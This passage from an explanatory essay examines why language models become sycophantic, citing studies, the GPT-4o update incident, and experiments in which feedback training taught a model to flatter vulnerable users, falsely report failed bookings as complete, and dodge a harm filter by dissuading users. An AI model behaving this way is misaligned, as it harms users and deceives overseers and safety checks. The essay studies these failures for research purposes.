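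Giving in during a conversation had a different origin. When the user objected without offering a reason or another answer, base models mostly kept their original answer. Every post-trained version abandoned its answer more often than its base model did, regardless of its initial confidence. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up answers they had strongly preferred about as often as those they had barely preferred. If they had been treating the objection as evidence, they should have given up the strongly preferred answers less often.

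Some of the post-trained versions that showed this second behaviour had learned only from example answers and had not yet gone through preference optimisation, so a model can start giving in without being trained on ratings. Training on ratings may still strengthen the tendency, and it may contribute indirectly if the example answers came from models already trained that way. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. The open models in the newer study had only 7 or 8 billion weights, so larger models may behave differently.

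### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

To stop the optimisation from increasing sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any reply that agrees with a user's false belief:

corrected score = r(x, y) − λ A(x, y)

A is 1 if the reply agrees and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty applies only to prompts that express a false belief. They calculate the smallest λ that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level. In the example about muscle, λ is 0.5. This lowers the score for agreement from 1.0 to 0.5, the same as the score for correction, and the model still agrees 40% of the time whatever the value of β. They prove that, of all models that agree no more often than the starting model, the resulting model is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced.

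The penalty would not make the model less sycophantic than it was at the start, so a model that began by deferring to users' claims, as the base models of Yao and colleagues did, would continue to do so. The penalty also depends on a system that can recognise agreement and identify false beliefs. Agreement can be hard to recognise when a reply endorses a belief only by leaving out the objections to it, and a model trained against an unreliable detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. Whether the smaller, calculated penalty preserves more of the benefits of training is still untested.

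### How the GPT-4o update went wrong

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented case in a widely used product, though almost everything known about its causes comes from OpenAI. The company had prepared several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together these changes, including a new signal from users' clicks, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

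The covariance theorem shows how such an adjustment could reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose the main signal scores correction 0.2 above agreement, while the clicks score agreement 0.5 above correction. If the clicks count for a fifth as much as the main signal, correction stays 0.1 ahead overall and training reduces agreement. If they count for three-fifths as much, agreement is 0.1 ahead and training increases it. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.

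Before the release, the model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they hadn't been told to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

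The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on clicks and on preferences between answers, which reflect much the same kind of judgement as the new reward signal. If people's liking for agreeable answers had distorted the training, it would also have improved the trial results. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, attributed the failure to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A user can immediately rate a reply that encourages them to open a bakery, but may not learn for a year whether the bakery was a good idea.

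The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions, which reduced the problem without altering the model's weights. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when users' ratings are good.

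OpenAI had seen memory make the sycophancy worse only in some cases. Memory could plausibly have given a flattering model something more specific to praise, but a user who had switched memory off that weekend would still have received answers from the same weights.

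## When training on feedback teaches a model to read its user

The formula for preference optimisation has no term for the user, but it does include the prompt, which the user wrote. When users rate the replies they receive, the same person supplies both the prompt and the rating. If how people write is related to which replies they rate highly, a model can get higher ratings by using cues in the user's writing, and training on those ratings will reward it for doing so.

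In-context user modelling and preference optimisation can each work without the other, but they combine when training teaches the model how to respond to what it infers about the user. Stored notes can provide further evidence for these inferences.

### When flattery pays

Suppose that a few users are susceptible to flattery and give it a score of 1, while everyone else finds it irritating and gives it −0.5. Honest replies score 0 with both groups. If p is the probability that the user is susceptible, given the conversation so far, flattery earns on average:

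p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−0.5) = 1.5p − 0.5

Flattery scores higher than honesty on average when the probability p that a user is susceptible to it is more than one third. If only 2% of users are susceptible and the model can't tell which ones, flattery scores an average of 0.47 less per reply than honesty, so training should make the model honest with everyone.

Now suppose that some users write "please just say yes", and susceptible users are 49 times as likely to write it as the others. Before the message, the odds that a user is susceptible are 1 to 49. The message multiplies those odds by 49, which makes them even, so p rises from 2% to 50%. Flattering a user who writes the message now earns 0.25 on average. The best policy is to flatter the users who write it and be honest with everyone else, even though half of those flattered will dislike it.

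Flattering only the users who give a particular cue would score higher than honesty with everyone if susceptible users were more than 24.5 times as likely as others to give it. But the overall incentive is weak. If 49% of susceptible users and 1% of the others write the phrase, the policy scores only about 0.005 more per conversation than honesty with everyone, and it isn't obvious that real training would find it. The model could get the same score by associating the phrase with flattery, without a concept of a susceptible person.

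Paid raters create less of this incentive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. The exception is when raters hold the conversations themselves, as they did for Anthropic's HH-RLHF data.

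### An experiment with simulated users

To find out whether training would discover such a policy, Williams and colleagues used language models in place of people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the openings of the conversations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, usually played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The experiment had four settings:

- In therapy conversations, the user describes a problem such as gambling or smoking and is tempted to give in to it.
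- In booking conversations, the user asks the chatbot to reserve a flight or a table. The booking tool always fails, but the user can't see that.
- In advice conversations, the user is unsure whether to try something risky. If they do, the simulation makes it a pleasant experience, which can raise their later ratings.
- In political conversations, the user asks a question that reveals their views.

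The chatbot was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. In each round it held many conversations, and the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as if users had clicked thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had clicked thumbs-down. They then updated the chatbot's weights with KTO, a method that learns from individual replies marked good or bad, and began another round with the new version.

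When every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to produce them within a few rounds. It told a pharmacist that her plan to take medicine from work and sell it for gambling money was "a clever one". In the booking conversations, it claimed that failed bookings had gone through. This is alarming but not very surprising, because every user rated these replies highly.

The researchers then divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to encouragement of their harmful habits, while the others preferred sound advice. Each conversation opened with notes about the user, formatted like a chatbot's stored memory. The notes described gameable users with traits such as trusting the chatbot too readily, and the others with traits such as independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while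 still giving the rest appropriate advice. In one example, the researchers gave the trained model two descriptions of a user that differed only in character traits, and it encouraged the harmful habit in one case and gave appropriate advice in the other.

This experiment combines all three ways a reply can come to fit its reader. The notes simulate a stored record, the model uses them while processing the context, and training on ratings has taught it how to respond.

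### How little the model needed to know

A note that more or less describes a user as gullible is an easy cue for a model to use, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues in groups where half the users were gameable.

The researchers first removed the notes, leaving the model with only the user's message. When the message made the type of user fairly clear, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the notes. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" in the notes may have made the model more careful. When the message revealed little about the user, the model struggled to tell the groups apart in one-turn conversations but did so easily in two-turn conversations.

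The researchers also gave both groups identical openings, so the model could tell them apart only by the users' later responses. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. The calculation predicts errors like these when the evidence is imperfect but flattery still increases reward on average. The test was also easier than it would have been with 2% gameable users. With payoffs like those in the example, a 50% starting probability that the user is gameable would make flattery worthwhile before the user typed anything.

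In the strangest version, the groups differed only in their favourite colour: gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to treat the groups differently faster than it did when the notes described gullibility. This shows that training can make a model target vulnerable people through any detail that happens to accompany their vulnerability, even without understanding them. The version with identical openings comes closer to reading a person, because the model had to use the user's reactions.

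### Safeguards and tests that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues found that mixing examples of good behaviour into training had little effect on the harmful behaviour. They took the examples from HH-RLHF and another safety dataset, and in one case these examples made up 75% of the training data.

They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the judge stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but the model learned instead to talk users out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. The researchers had told the judge that hiding errors from the user counted as deception, but putting someone off a trip is harder to recognise as hiding an error.

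Standard tests mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour. The researchers ran two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a test for toxic language. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original, and the difference disappeared when only 2% of therapy users had been gameable. A model that misbehaves only with certain users will pass a test that doesn't include anyone like them. The extra safety data improved the test scores without removing the harmful behaviour, which made it even harder to detect.

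The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, which it hadn't done during training. It nearly always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and was often willing to deceive the user for that purpose. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). They acknowledge that written reasoning may not match the computation that produces a reply.

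The harmful behaviour also emerged in three models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest with 27 billion weights, so it wasn't limited to one small Llama model.

### What the simulation leaves open

The researchers' prompts shaped how the simulated users rated replies, so the experiment can't show how many susceptible people exist or how reliably they click. It does show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of such users. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, including the booking tool that always fails. They argue that this matters less because even a small minority of real users who reward harmful replies could be enough to teach a model this behaviour. Their warning is reasonable, though real clicks are sparser and noisier than a rating for every reply.

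Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead people judging answers to factual and coding questions. But misleading judges in general is different from picking out particular users. The GPT-4o update showed that clicks can contribute to flattery in a real product, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model singled anyone out.

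Later work gives a reason to doubt that what models learn from simulated users carries over to people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained an assistant with a language model that played the user. The assistant scored higher with the simulated user, but real people liked it no better than the untrained version. The training was meant to make the assistant helpful, so the study doesn't directly test manipulation, but manipulative tactics that work on a Llama model playing a gambler might also fail on real gamblers.

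### Whether the model misjudges what the user wants

In the experiment with gameable users, the model read people correctly and used what it learned against them. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that everyday sycophancy arises instead because models misread their users, assuming that people want reassurance when many want information.

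Either error can produce flattery. Suppose a comforting reply scores 1 from people who want comfort and −2 from people who want a frank assessment, while a frank assessment scores 0 from both. Comfort then has the higher average score only when the probability that the user wants it exceeds two thirds. A model might comfort too many people because it overestimates that probability, or because raters penalize unwanted comfort too lightly.

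To find out what models assume about users, Cheng and colleagues gave the models users' messages and asked for the three most likely "mental models" of the person, with a probability for each. Some messages asked for personal advice or described conflicts. Others came from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the researchers chose posts whose writers were in the wrong. The most common two-word phrase in the descriptions here was "seeking validation". For the Reddit posts, it appeared in 28% of descriptions from GPT-4o and 27% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For a sample of ordinary chatbot conversations, the descriptions were mostly about creative writing.

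The researchers also had models score each user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, such as seeking emotional support, seeking information and being right. The largest models agreed moderately well with human annotators, at about 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In eight long conversations from people who had suffered serious harm after chatbots reinforced their delusions, scores for the assumptions linked to sycophancy rose over time when GPT-4o or Gemini did the scoring. The scores fell when Llama-70B did it, which the researchers think may be because it handles long texts less well.

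A model's reports about its user can differ from what its activations encode, so Cheng and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models. In the larger model, the probes explained 64% of the variation in the scores on average, and 91% for emotional support. But GPT-4o and Gemini supplied many of those scores. If a probe can predict Gemini's judgement from Llama's activations, then those activations contain the relevant information, but Llama may not have reached the same judgement. The researchers accept that the directions they found may partly capture features of the language.

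### Steering the assumptions

The steering results are more informative. The researchers steered along each probe's direction and measured three kinds of social sycophancy on a five-point scale: offering emotional validation, avoiding clear statements, and accepting a doubtful premise.

Strengthening assumptions such as "this user wants emotional support" produced more validation and vaguer replies. Strengthening "this user wants information" or "this user wants practical help" reduced validation and made the model slightly less likely to accept doubtful premises. Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the replies more evasive, possibly because the model treated being objective as not taking sides.

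Cheng and colleagues compared this with steering along directions trained on sycophancy itself. That reduced sycophancy by a similar amount but lowered the quality of the replies by more than half, whereas steering along the assumption directions lowered it by about 10% at most. They take this difference as a sign that the message leads to assumptions, which then lead to the sycophantic reply. The result is suggestive, but they measured quality with a reward model, and reward models can give higher scores to replies that agree with the user.

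Steering had much less effect on answers to factual questions that included a wrong guess, and to questions that contained false beliefs about cancer. A wrong assumption about what users want may therefore explain misplaced comfort better than factual errors. If a model lacks the information needed to recognize a false claim about chemotherapy, changing its assumptions about the patient won't correct the error.

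### What people expect from an AI and from a person

Cheng and colleagues think that models learn their assumptions from conversations between people. Someone who asks a friend "did I mess up?" often wants comfort, while someone who asks a chatbot the same thing may want an answer. To test this, they showed two groups of crowd-workers the same questions. The first group imagined asking an AI system and chose the kind of support they would mainly expect from it. The second group chose what the person asking was mainly seeking, with no mention of AI.

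On questions written to hint at a wish for validation, 94% of choices in the human condition were for reassurance or empathy, compared with 58% in the AI condition. On the Reddit posts, the figures were 68% and 54%. Under the invented payoffs above, a model that relied on the 94% figure would offer comfort, but one that relied on the 58% figure would not.

However, the two groups answered slightly different questions. People can want comfort from a chatbot without expecting to get it, so part of the gap may reflect low expectations of machines. The researchers partly addressed this with a second task, in which annotators judged what the writer of either a "message" or a "user message to an AI" wanted. They again associated practical help and information more with the AI than with a person.

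Even in the AI condition, most choices on both sets of questions were for reassurance or empathy, so a model that assumed users wanted these would be right more often than not. But a correct assumption can still lead to a bad reply. The bakery owner was hoping for a yes, so a model that inferred this was right about her, but its praise was still poor advice.

### Where the two explanations make different predictions

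Shapira and colleagues attribute rising sycophancy to raters' preference for agreement, which training then amplifies. The explanation based on wrong assumptions makes different predictions in at least three situations:

| Test | If the model misjudges what users want | If raters reward agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the model before it has trained on ratings | It should already assume that users want reassurance, and flatter them | It should flatter less, and training on ratings should increase this |
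| Have the user say convincingly that she wants criticism | Flattery should drop sharply | Flattery should continue, unless raters preferred criticism when users asked for it |
| Keep the assumption fixed by steering while training on ratings | Flattery should change little | Flattery should still increase |

Nobody appears to have run the last of these tests. Cheng and colleagues examined only post-trained models, so their results can't show whether the assumptions came from human conversations or from raters. Yao and colleagues' mixed results bear on the first test. They found that base models already gave weight to users' claims, but that giving in to a bare objection mostly appeared during post-training. They used factual questions, for which assumptions about comfort seem to matter least.

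Both explanations could be partly right. If raters prefer warm replies, training might increase warmth by strengthening the model's assumption that users want reassurance. Steering that assumption would then reduce sycophancy, as Cheng and colleagues found, even though training on the ratings had caused it.

### Why training can discourage questions

When it is unclear what a user wants, a chatbot can ask. People constantly do this in conversation to establish common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions. But training on ratings may make a model less likely to ask.

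Suppose the bakery owner's figures leave out the rent, and she is equally likely to have forgotten it or to pay none because her aunt owns the building. If the model guesses, its reply is worth 1 when the guess is right and 0 when it is wrong, or 0.5 on average. If the model asks about the rent, the question is worth 0 by itself, but her answer allows the next reply to be right. If we subtract 0.2 for her trouble in answering, the question is worth 0.8 over the whole conversation. A rater who sees only one reply may still prefer the guess, because it contains an answer.

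Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared models with people in emotional support, teaching and persuasion, where establishing common ground matters. They took real conversations and had GPT-3.5 write each of the expert's messages, given the conversation up to that point. They counted follow-up questions, clarifying questions and brief acknowledgements such as "I see". On average, the models' messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these.

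For emotional support, the researchers also tried instructing GPT-3.5 to ask questions and acknowledge what the person had said:

| Share of messages | Human supporters | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 27.9% | 10.8% | 42.3% |
| Acknowledgements | 12.9% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Clarifying questions | 3.1% | 0% | 1.2% |

The instructions made the model ask far more follow-up questions than people did, but still rarely at the points in the conversation where people asked them. Asking well seems to depend on recognising when something is missing, and a general instruction to ask doesn't give the model that ability.

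To look for a cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at ten points in each stage of training. Training on example answers made no clear difference. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which updates the weights from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. The longer DPO continued, the less the model agreed with people about when to ask or acknowledge. The training favoured replies without questions, since 13.8% of the better replies in the data contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the worse ones.

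This is fairly good evidence that preference training can reduce attention to what the other person has left unclear, but weaker evidence that it makes models ask fewer questions overall. In the final Mistral model, follow-up questions became rarer, but acknowledgements and clarifying questions became slightly more common. In a separate set of Llama models trained on human ratings, such acts became rarer on average and agreement with people fell by about 40%. All these models are now old. A model that asks few questions may also still represent its uncertainty about the user, but have learned in training not to act on it.

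### Who asks whom in real conversations

A later study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), analysed logs of real conversations from Microsoft's Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Users asked nearly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots did, and clarified something in 6% of their messages, compared with 2% for the chatbots. The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages, possibly as a substitute for finding out what the user wanted.

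People who played the assistant in a third set of conversations also clarified in only 2% of their messages, which makes the comparison on clarification less damning for the chatbots. Those tasks were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But users corrected the human assistants in 3% of messages and the chatbots in 18%, which suggests that the chatbots misunderstood more often and needed to ask more. Misunderstandings also tended to persist. On WildChat, 12% of users' opening messages were attempts to fix a misunderstanding, and after one such message, there was a 30% chance that the next would be another.

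Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from 1,740 opening messages, some clear and some as vague as "I need to remove a heart". Models from 2024 and early 2025 responded appropriately to 96% of the messages that needed no question, but asked the right kind of question for only 2% of the others. Newer models may do better. The answer key deserves some caution because it came from a program that predicted how each user would continue, and that program was only modestly better than chance overall, although the researchers kept only the predictions that were correct and most confident. The study didn't test whether training on ratings had caused the models to ask so rarely.

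### Rewarding the whole conversation

If the trouble is that raters judge one reply at a time, developers could reward a reply for what happens after it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do this with a simulated user. GPT-4o-mini receives a goal, such as getting help with a particular article, and plays someone who pursues it. For each possible reply, the system continues the conversation a few turns, often in several different ways, and scores the results:

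reward for a reply = average of R(conversation so far + reply + simulated future)

R rises when the conversation achieves the user's goal and when another language model judges it engaging, and it falls as the user has more to read and write. A clarifying question can now earn a high reward because the simulated user's answer improves the final result. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between performance and computation.

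The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way. On a set of questions from outside the training tasks, some of them deliberately ambiguous, the model asked for clarification much more often when it was needed, but also when it wasn't:

| | Asked about an ambiguous question | Directly answered a clear question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 16.3% | 90.4% |
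| After CollabLLM training | 52.8% | 72.3% |

This looks partly like better judgement and partly like a general habit of asking. Even so, in a study where 201 crowd-workers each wrote a document with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original Llama. One participant complained that the original had "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Some who used the trained model complained that it asked for information they had already given, which a model that kept track of its user wouldn't do.

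Wu and colleagues used a language model instructed to act like a user. Suh and colleagues tested how much that choice matters by training the same small assistant several times, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model playing a role, and another had learned from real users' messages in WildChat. In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator to the untrained one 58% of the time.

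Giving the role-player a personality, such as impatience, helped in automated tests but didn't close the gap. Using a larger model as the role-player made little difference, whereas a larger simulator trained on real messages produced a better assistant. Suh and colleagues think role-players are too cooperative and predictable. Real people phrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed, and an assistant that never encounters this doesn't learn to handle it. The gains were largest in creative writing, role-play and editing, where success depends on what the user wants, with no clear gain in mathematics or coding.

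This suggests that some of a model's skill at reading a simulated user is specific to that simulator. It doesn't refute the CollabLLM result, because the assistants, tasks and rewards were different.

The benefit to the user depends on the reward as much as on the realism of the simulator. Williams and colleagues used the user's approval as the reward. Suh and colleagues used language models as judges and gave them a summary of the user's goal. The assistant didn't have the summary, so it could score well only by working out the goal from the conversation. This directly rewards modelling the user, which should help someone who wants a text shortened. But if the summary listed reassurance about her plan as the bakery owner's goal, the same training would reward an assistant for detecting that and reassuring her.

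## How to tell which mechanism produced a given reply

The chatbot's praise for the bakery plan could have come from the owner's wording, a stored note or the model's training. To find out which, the owner has to change one of these at a time and see whether the praise becomes less common. She also needs a definition of praise that two people would apply in the same way. For example, she could count a reply as praise if it encourages her to go ahead and doesn't mention the missing rent.

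She should first rule out a simpler explanation, that the model failed to detect the missing rent. She can paste only her figures into a separate chat and ask which of a bakery's usual costs are absent. If the answer includes rent, the model could have pointed out the omission the first time.

### What the bakery owner can test herself

She can send the exact same message in a temporary chat with personalisation off. A new account also avoids any settings she has forgotten, though it might run a different model if it is on a different plan. In either case, the model could still have some information about who is writing. Zhong and colleagues note that models can identify some authors from writing style alone, though this is unlikely to matter for a baker who has published nothing.

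If the praise becomes rarer with memory off, something in memory probably contributed, but she won't know what. She can test a particular note by pasting its text into the temporary chat. The test is imperfect because a model may treat the same words differently depending on where they appear. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as e-mails, and put it in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. The answers followed the preference between 43% and 58% of the time, depending on the combination. So even if the pasted note has no effect, the stored one might have had some.

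Next, she can keep the plan and change only the cues about herself. She could change "I've barely slept for a week" to "I've been painting the kitchen for a week", and her hopeful question to "Is this plan good?" She shouldn't add "please be brutal", because a model can follow that instruction without inferring anything about her.

Removing every cue is harder. "My savings" shows that the plan is hers and that she has a lot to lose. She could present the plan as a stranger's, but reviewing a stranger's plan is a different task from advising its owner.

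A model may also make assumptions about the user when it has no cues. Holmov and colleagues averaged the user representations in three open models and found that the default user was male, European, middle-income, emotionally neutral and well-meaning. The models were confident only that the user was well-meaning. If the praise remains when the message is neutral, the model may praise everyone, or it may assume by default that users want encouragement.

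Follow-up requests can help when one reply fits several explanations. Li and colleagues used this approach to infer what personalised agents had retained about their users, choosing each follow-up to test a particular hypothesis. The bakery owner could open a new chat and calmly ask for feedback on something unrelated, such as a menu. If the system has stored that she dislikes criticism, this feedback should be softened too, but her anxiety in tonight's chat shouldn't affect it.

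### What each explanation predicts

Each column of the table assumes a single cause. "Same" means that praise is about as common as it was when she sent her original message with memory on. The last two columns are mixed cases, in which preference optimisation has taught the model to praise only certain users.

| Comparison | Inference from her message | Stored note | Trained to praise everyone | Trained to praise anxious users | Trained to praise users with such a note |
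|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message, memory off | Same | Less | Same | Same | Less |
| Neutral message, memory on | Less | Same | Same | Less | Same |
| Neutral message, memory off | Less | Less | Same | Less | Less |
| Original message and note, model before preference optimisation | Same | Same | Less | Less | Less |
| Original message and note, inferred wish for reassurance reduced inside the model | Less | Perhaps less | Same | Probably less | Perhaps less |

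The bakery owner can run the first three comparisons, but these can't show whether preference optimisation taught the model to comfort anxious people. A model that learned to do this from ordinary text would give the same results. Only the comparison in the fourth row can distinguish the two explanations, and it requires an earlier version of the model.

The fourth comparison is most useful with both versions of her message. These invented figures show how often a model might praise the plan if training had taught it to praise anxious users:

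| | Neutral message | Anxious message |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference optimisation | 20% | 25% |
| After preference optimisation | 25% | 80% |

Anxious wording adds 5 percentage points before training and 55 afterwards, so its effect grew by 50 points during training. If training had made the model praise everyone more, both columns would have risen by similar amounts.

### Chance and hidden instructions

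She needs many replies to each version of the message. If a model praises the plan 70% of the time whatever she changes, a single pair of replies will still differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), with one praising the plan and the other not. With 20 replies to each version, a gap between 70% and 50% is only about 1.3 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance gap), so it could easily be luck. With 100 replies to each, the gap is about 2.9 times its standard error and much harder to dismiss as luck. Someone who doesn't know which version produced each reply should count how many praise the plan.

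She should also alternate between the two versions of her message, because the company can change the product without telling her. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions late one night to reduce the flattery from its April 2025 update. If she had tested one version that evening and the other the next morning, she might have thought her wording caused a difference that came from OpenAI's change.

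Hidden instructions may also explain praise that persists in all her tests. If the company tells the model to be warm and encouraging, that instruction is probably present in every chat, including temporary ones. The praise would then look like an effect of training, although the instruction behind it is in the context and not in the weights. Someone who runs an open model can avoid this problem by writing the instructions themselves.

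### Comparisons that need the weights

Anyone with suitable hardware can compare an open model before and after preference optimisation if the developer has published both versions. The best comparison is between the versions immediately before and after this stage, because a base model differs from the finished chatbot in much more than preference training.

Even consecutive versions may differ in other ways, because developers can add safety training or new example answers at the same time. A cleaner experiment would be to train two copies of the same model, one on ratings that favour agreement and the other on ratings that don't. Only the developer can do this for ChatGPT or Claude.

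With open weights, researchers can also change what the model infers about the user while keeping the message fixed. Holmov and colleagues did this with harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of them at first, but only 62% after the researchers shifted its representation of the user's intent from hostile towards harmless. Equally large changes in random directions had a much weaker effect, as did changing the user's inferred gender. This is good evidence that the model's impression of the user's intent affected its refusals.

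The same approach could test the bakery reply, since the attributes they studied include stress and wanting confirmation. But such attributes may be hard to separate. In their results, the direction for harmless intent was almost the same as those for trusting AI, tolerating its errors and being conversational, with an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1. A push meant to make the bakery owner seem less stressed might also make her seem to want confirmation less.

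When editing a model's representation of the user doesn't change its reply as expected, it is hard to tell why. In an informal experiment, a researcher steered Gemma-2-9B towards treating a beginner as an expert programmer. Its answers became less wordy, but it never taught the harder of two methods, however strong the steering. The model's representation of the user may not have affected which method it taught, or the researcher may have steered along a direction that represented expertise poorly.

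Results from Llama or Gemma can't establish why ChatGPT praised a particular plan. OpenAI would have to examine its own model. Anthropic's researchers have done similar work on Claude, reading user traits from its activations, and describe it in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. If OpenAI keeps records of which notes and instructions went into the context, it could also check those.

### Why asking the model is weak evidence

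The bakery owner could ask ChatGPT what it had assumed about her. The answer might be right, but models' reports about their users are unreliable.

In an informal experiment, a researcher gave Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, 600 role-played conversations with users from four age groups. When asked for the user's age group, the model mostly answered "child", although some probes identified the group from the model's activations with about 95% accuracy. The model also did badly when told to include a random six-character code that stood for the age group, so the problem wasn't only a reluctance to state someone's age.

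One reader objected that the probes might be detecting the topic of the conversation, or relying on the sentence the researcher had added, "I think the age of this user is". The reader asked for results on conversations unlike the training data. The objection is serious because word counts alone did well on such conversations, so the model may not have inferred anything about the user.

The scoring may have contributed too. If an answer named several age groups, the researcher counted the first, and the question listed "child" first. A reply that just repeated the options would have counted as "child". The experiment shows that a probe and a model's report can disagree, but it doesn't show that the model had a correct picture of the user and failed to report it.

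In larger tests by Choi and colleagues, asking Llama-3.1-8B directly about the user often worked well, though less so for gender. On real conversations, the larger Llama-3.1-70B identified the user's gender correctly only 26% of the time when asked an open question and 6% of the time with multiple choice. A decoder that read its activations scored 47%. Guessing between men and women would score far above 6%, so the model was probably avoiding the question. The researchers suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable.

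Indirect questions can avoid such refusals, but they can also lead the model to make the assumption they are meant to detect. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama models to write a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female. Anyone using this method should also ask the question in an empty conversation to see what the model assumes by default.

Some evidence is more favourable to asking a model what it assumes about the user. When Cheng and colleagues had models state their assumptions before replying, models that gave a user a higher rating for wanting emotional support also gave more emotional validation (an average correlation of 0.62). But stating the assumptions sometimes made the replies more sycophantic. Asking first may therefore change the reply the bakery owner is trying to explain, so she should ask in a separate copy of the conversation.

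*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) studied models' beliefs about how likely events were. The researchers inferred each belief from many of a model's responses. In the best models, a single stated probability predicted the model's other responses over 90% as well as the inferred belief did. Weaker models' stated probabilities were much less informative. Good models might therefore also report some assumptions about users accurately, but post-training gives them more reason to avoid guessing a user's gender than to avoid estimating the chance of an event.

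### Asking what the model would have done

The bakery owner might instead ask the model whether it would have praised the plan if she had sounded calm. To answer, the model has to predict its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this ability in 12 models on nine sets of tasks. In the sycophancy test, the models predicted how often they would abandon correct answers in subjects from a general knowledge exam when a user objected. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly predicted that it would never do so in any subject.

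Across all the tasks, the correlation between the models' predictions and their behaviour was only 0.04 when they had just a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact questions. They did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28). The largest models predicted their own behaviour no better than the smaller ones. Models also predicted harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points less often for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model's claim that it would have criticised a calm person's plan is therefore poor evidence of what it would have done.

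### Reading the model's reasoning

Some products show the reasoning a model produced before its reply, but newer models from several families rarely mention the user's identity there, even when it affects their behaviour. Gema and colleagues also found that reasoning often leaves out a decision to fit the answer to the user's preferences. All 15 models mentioned such decisions less often when they had to infer the preference than when the text stated it, and less often when the information came from a tool than when it was in the user's message.

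To check that the answers depended on these preferences, Gema and colleagues also gave the models the same questions without any information about the user. They counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without this information. This makes it less likely that the model would have given the same answer anyway, though some answers may still have matched the preference by chance.

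Telling the models to name their sources and explain how each shaped the answer didn't reliably help. It reduced the difference between tools and messages in seven models but increased it in four. In some of the seven, the difference shrank mainly because the models became less open about using information from the user's message. So if the reasoning behind the bakery reply mentions her lost sleep, that is a useful lead to test by changing the message, but her lost sleep may have affected the reply even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.
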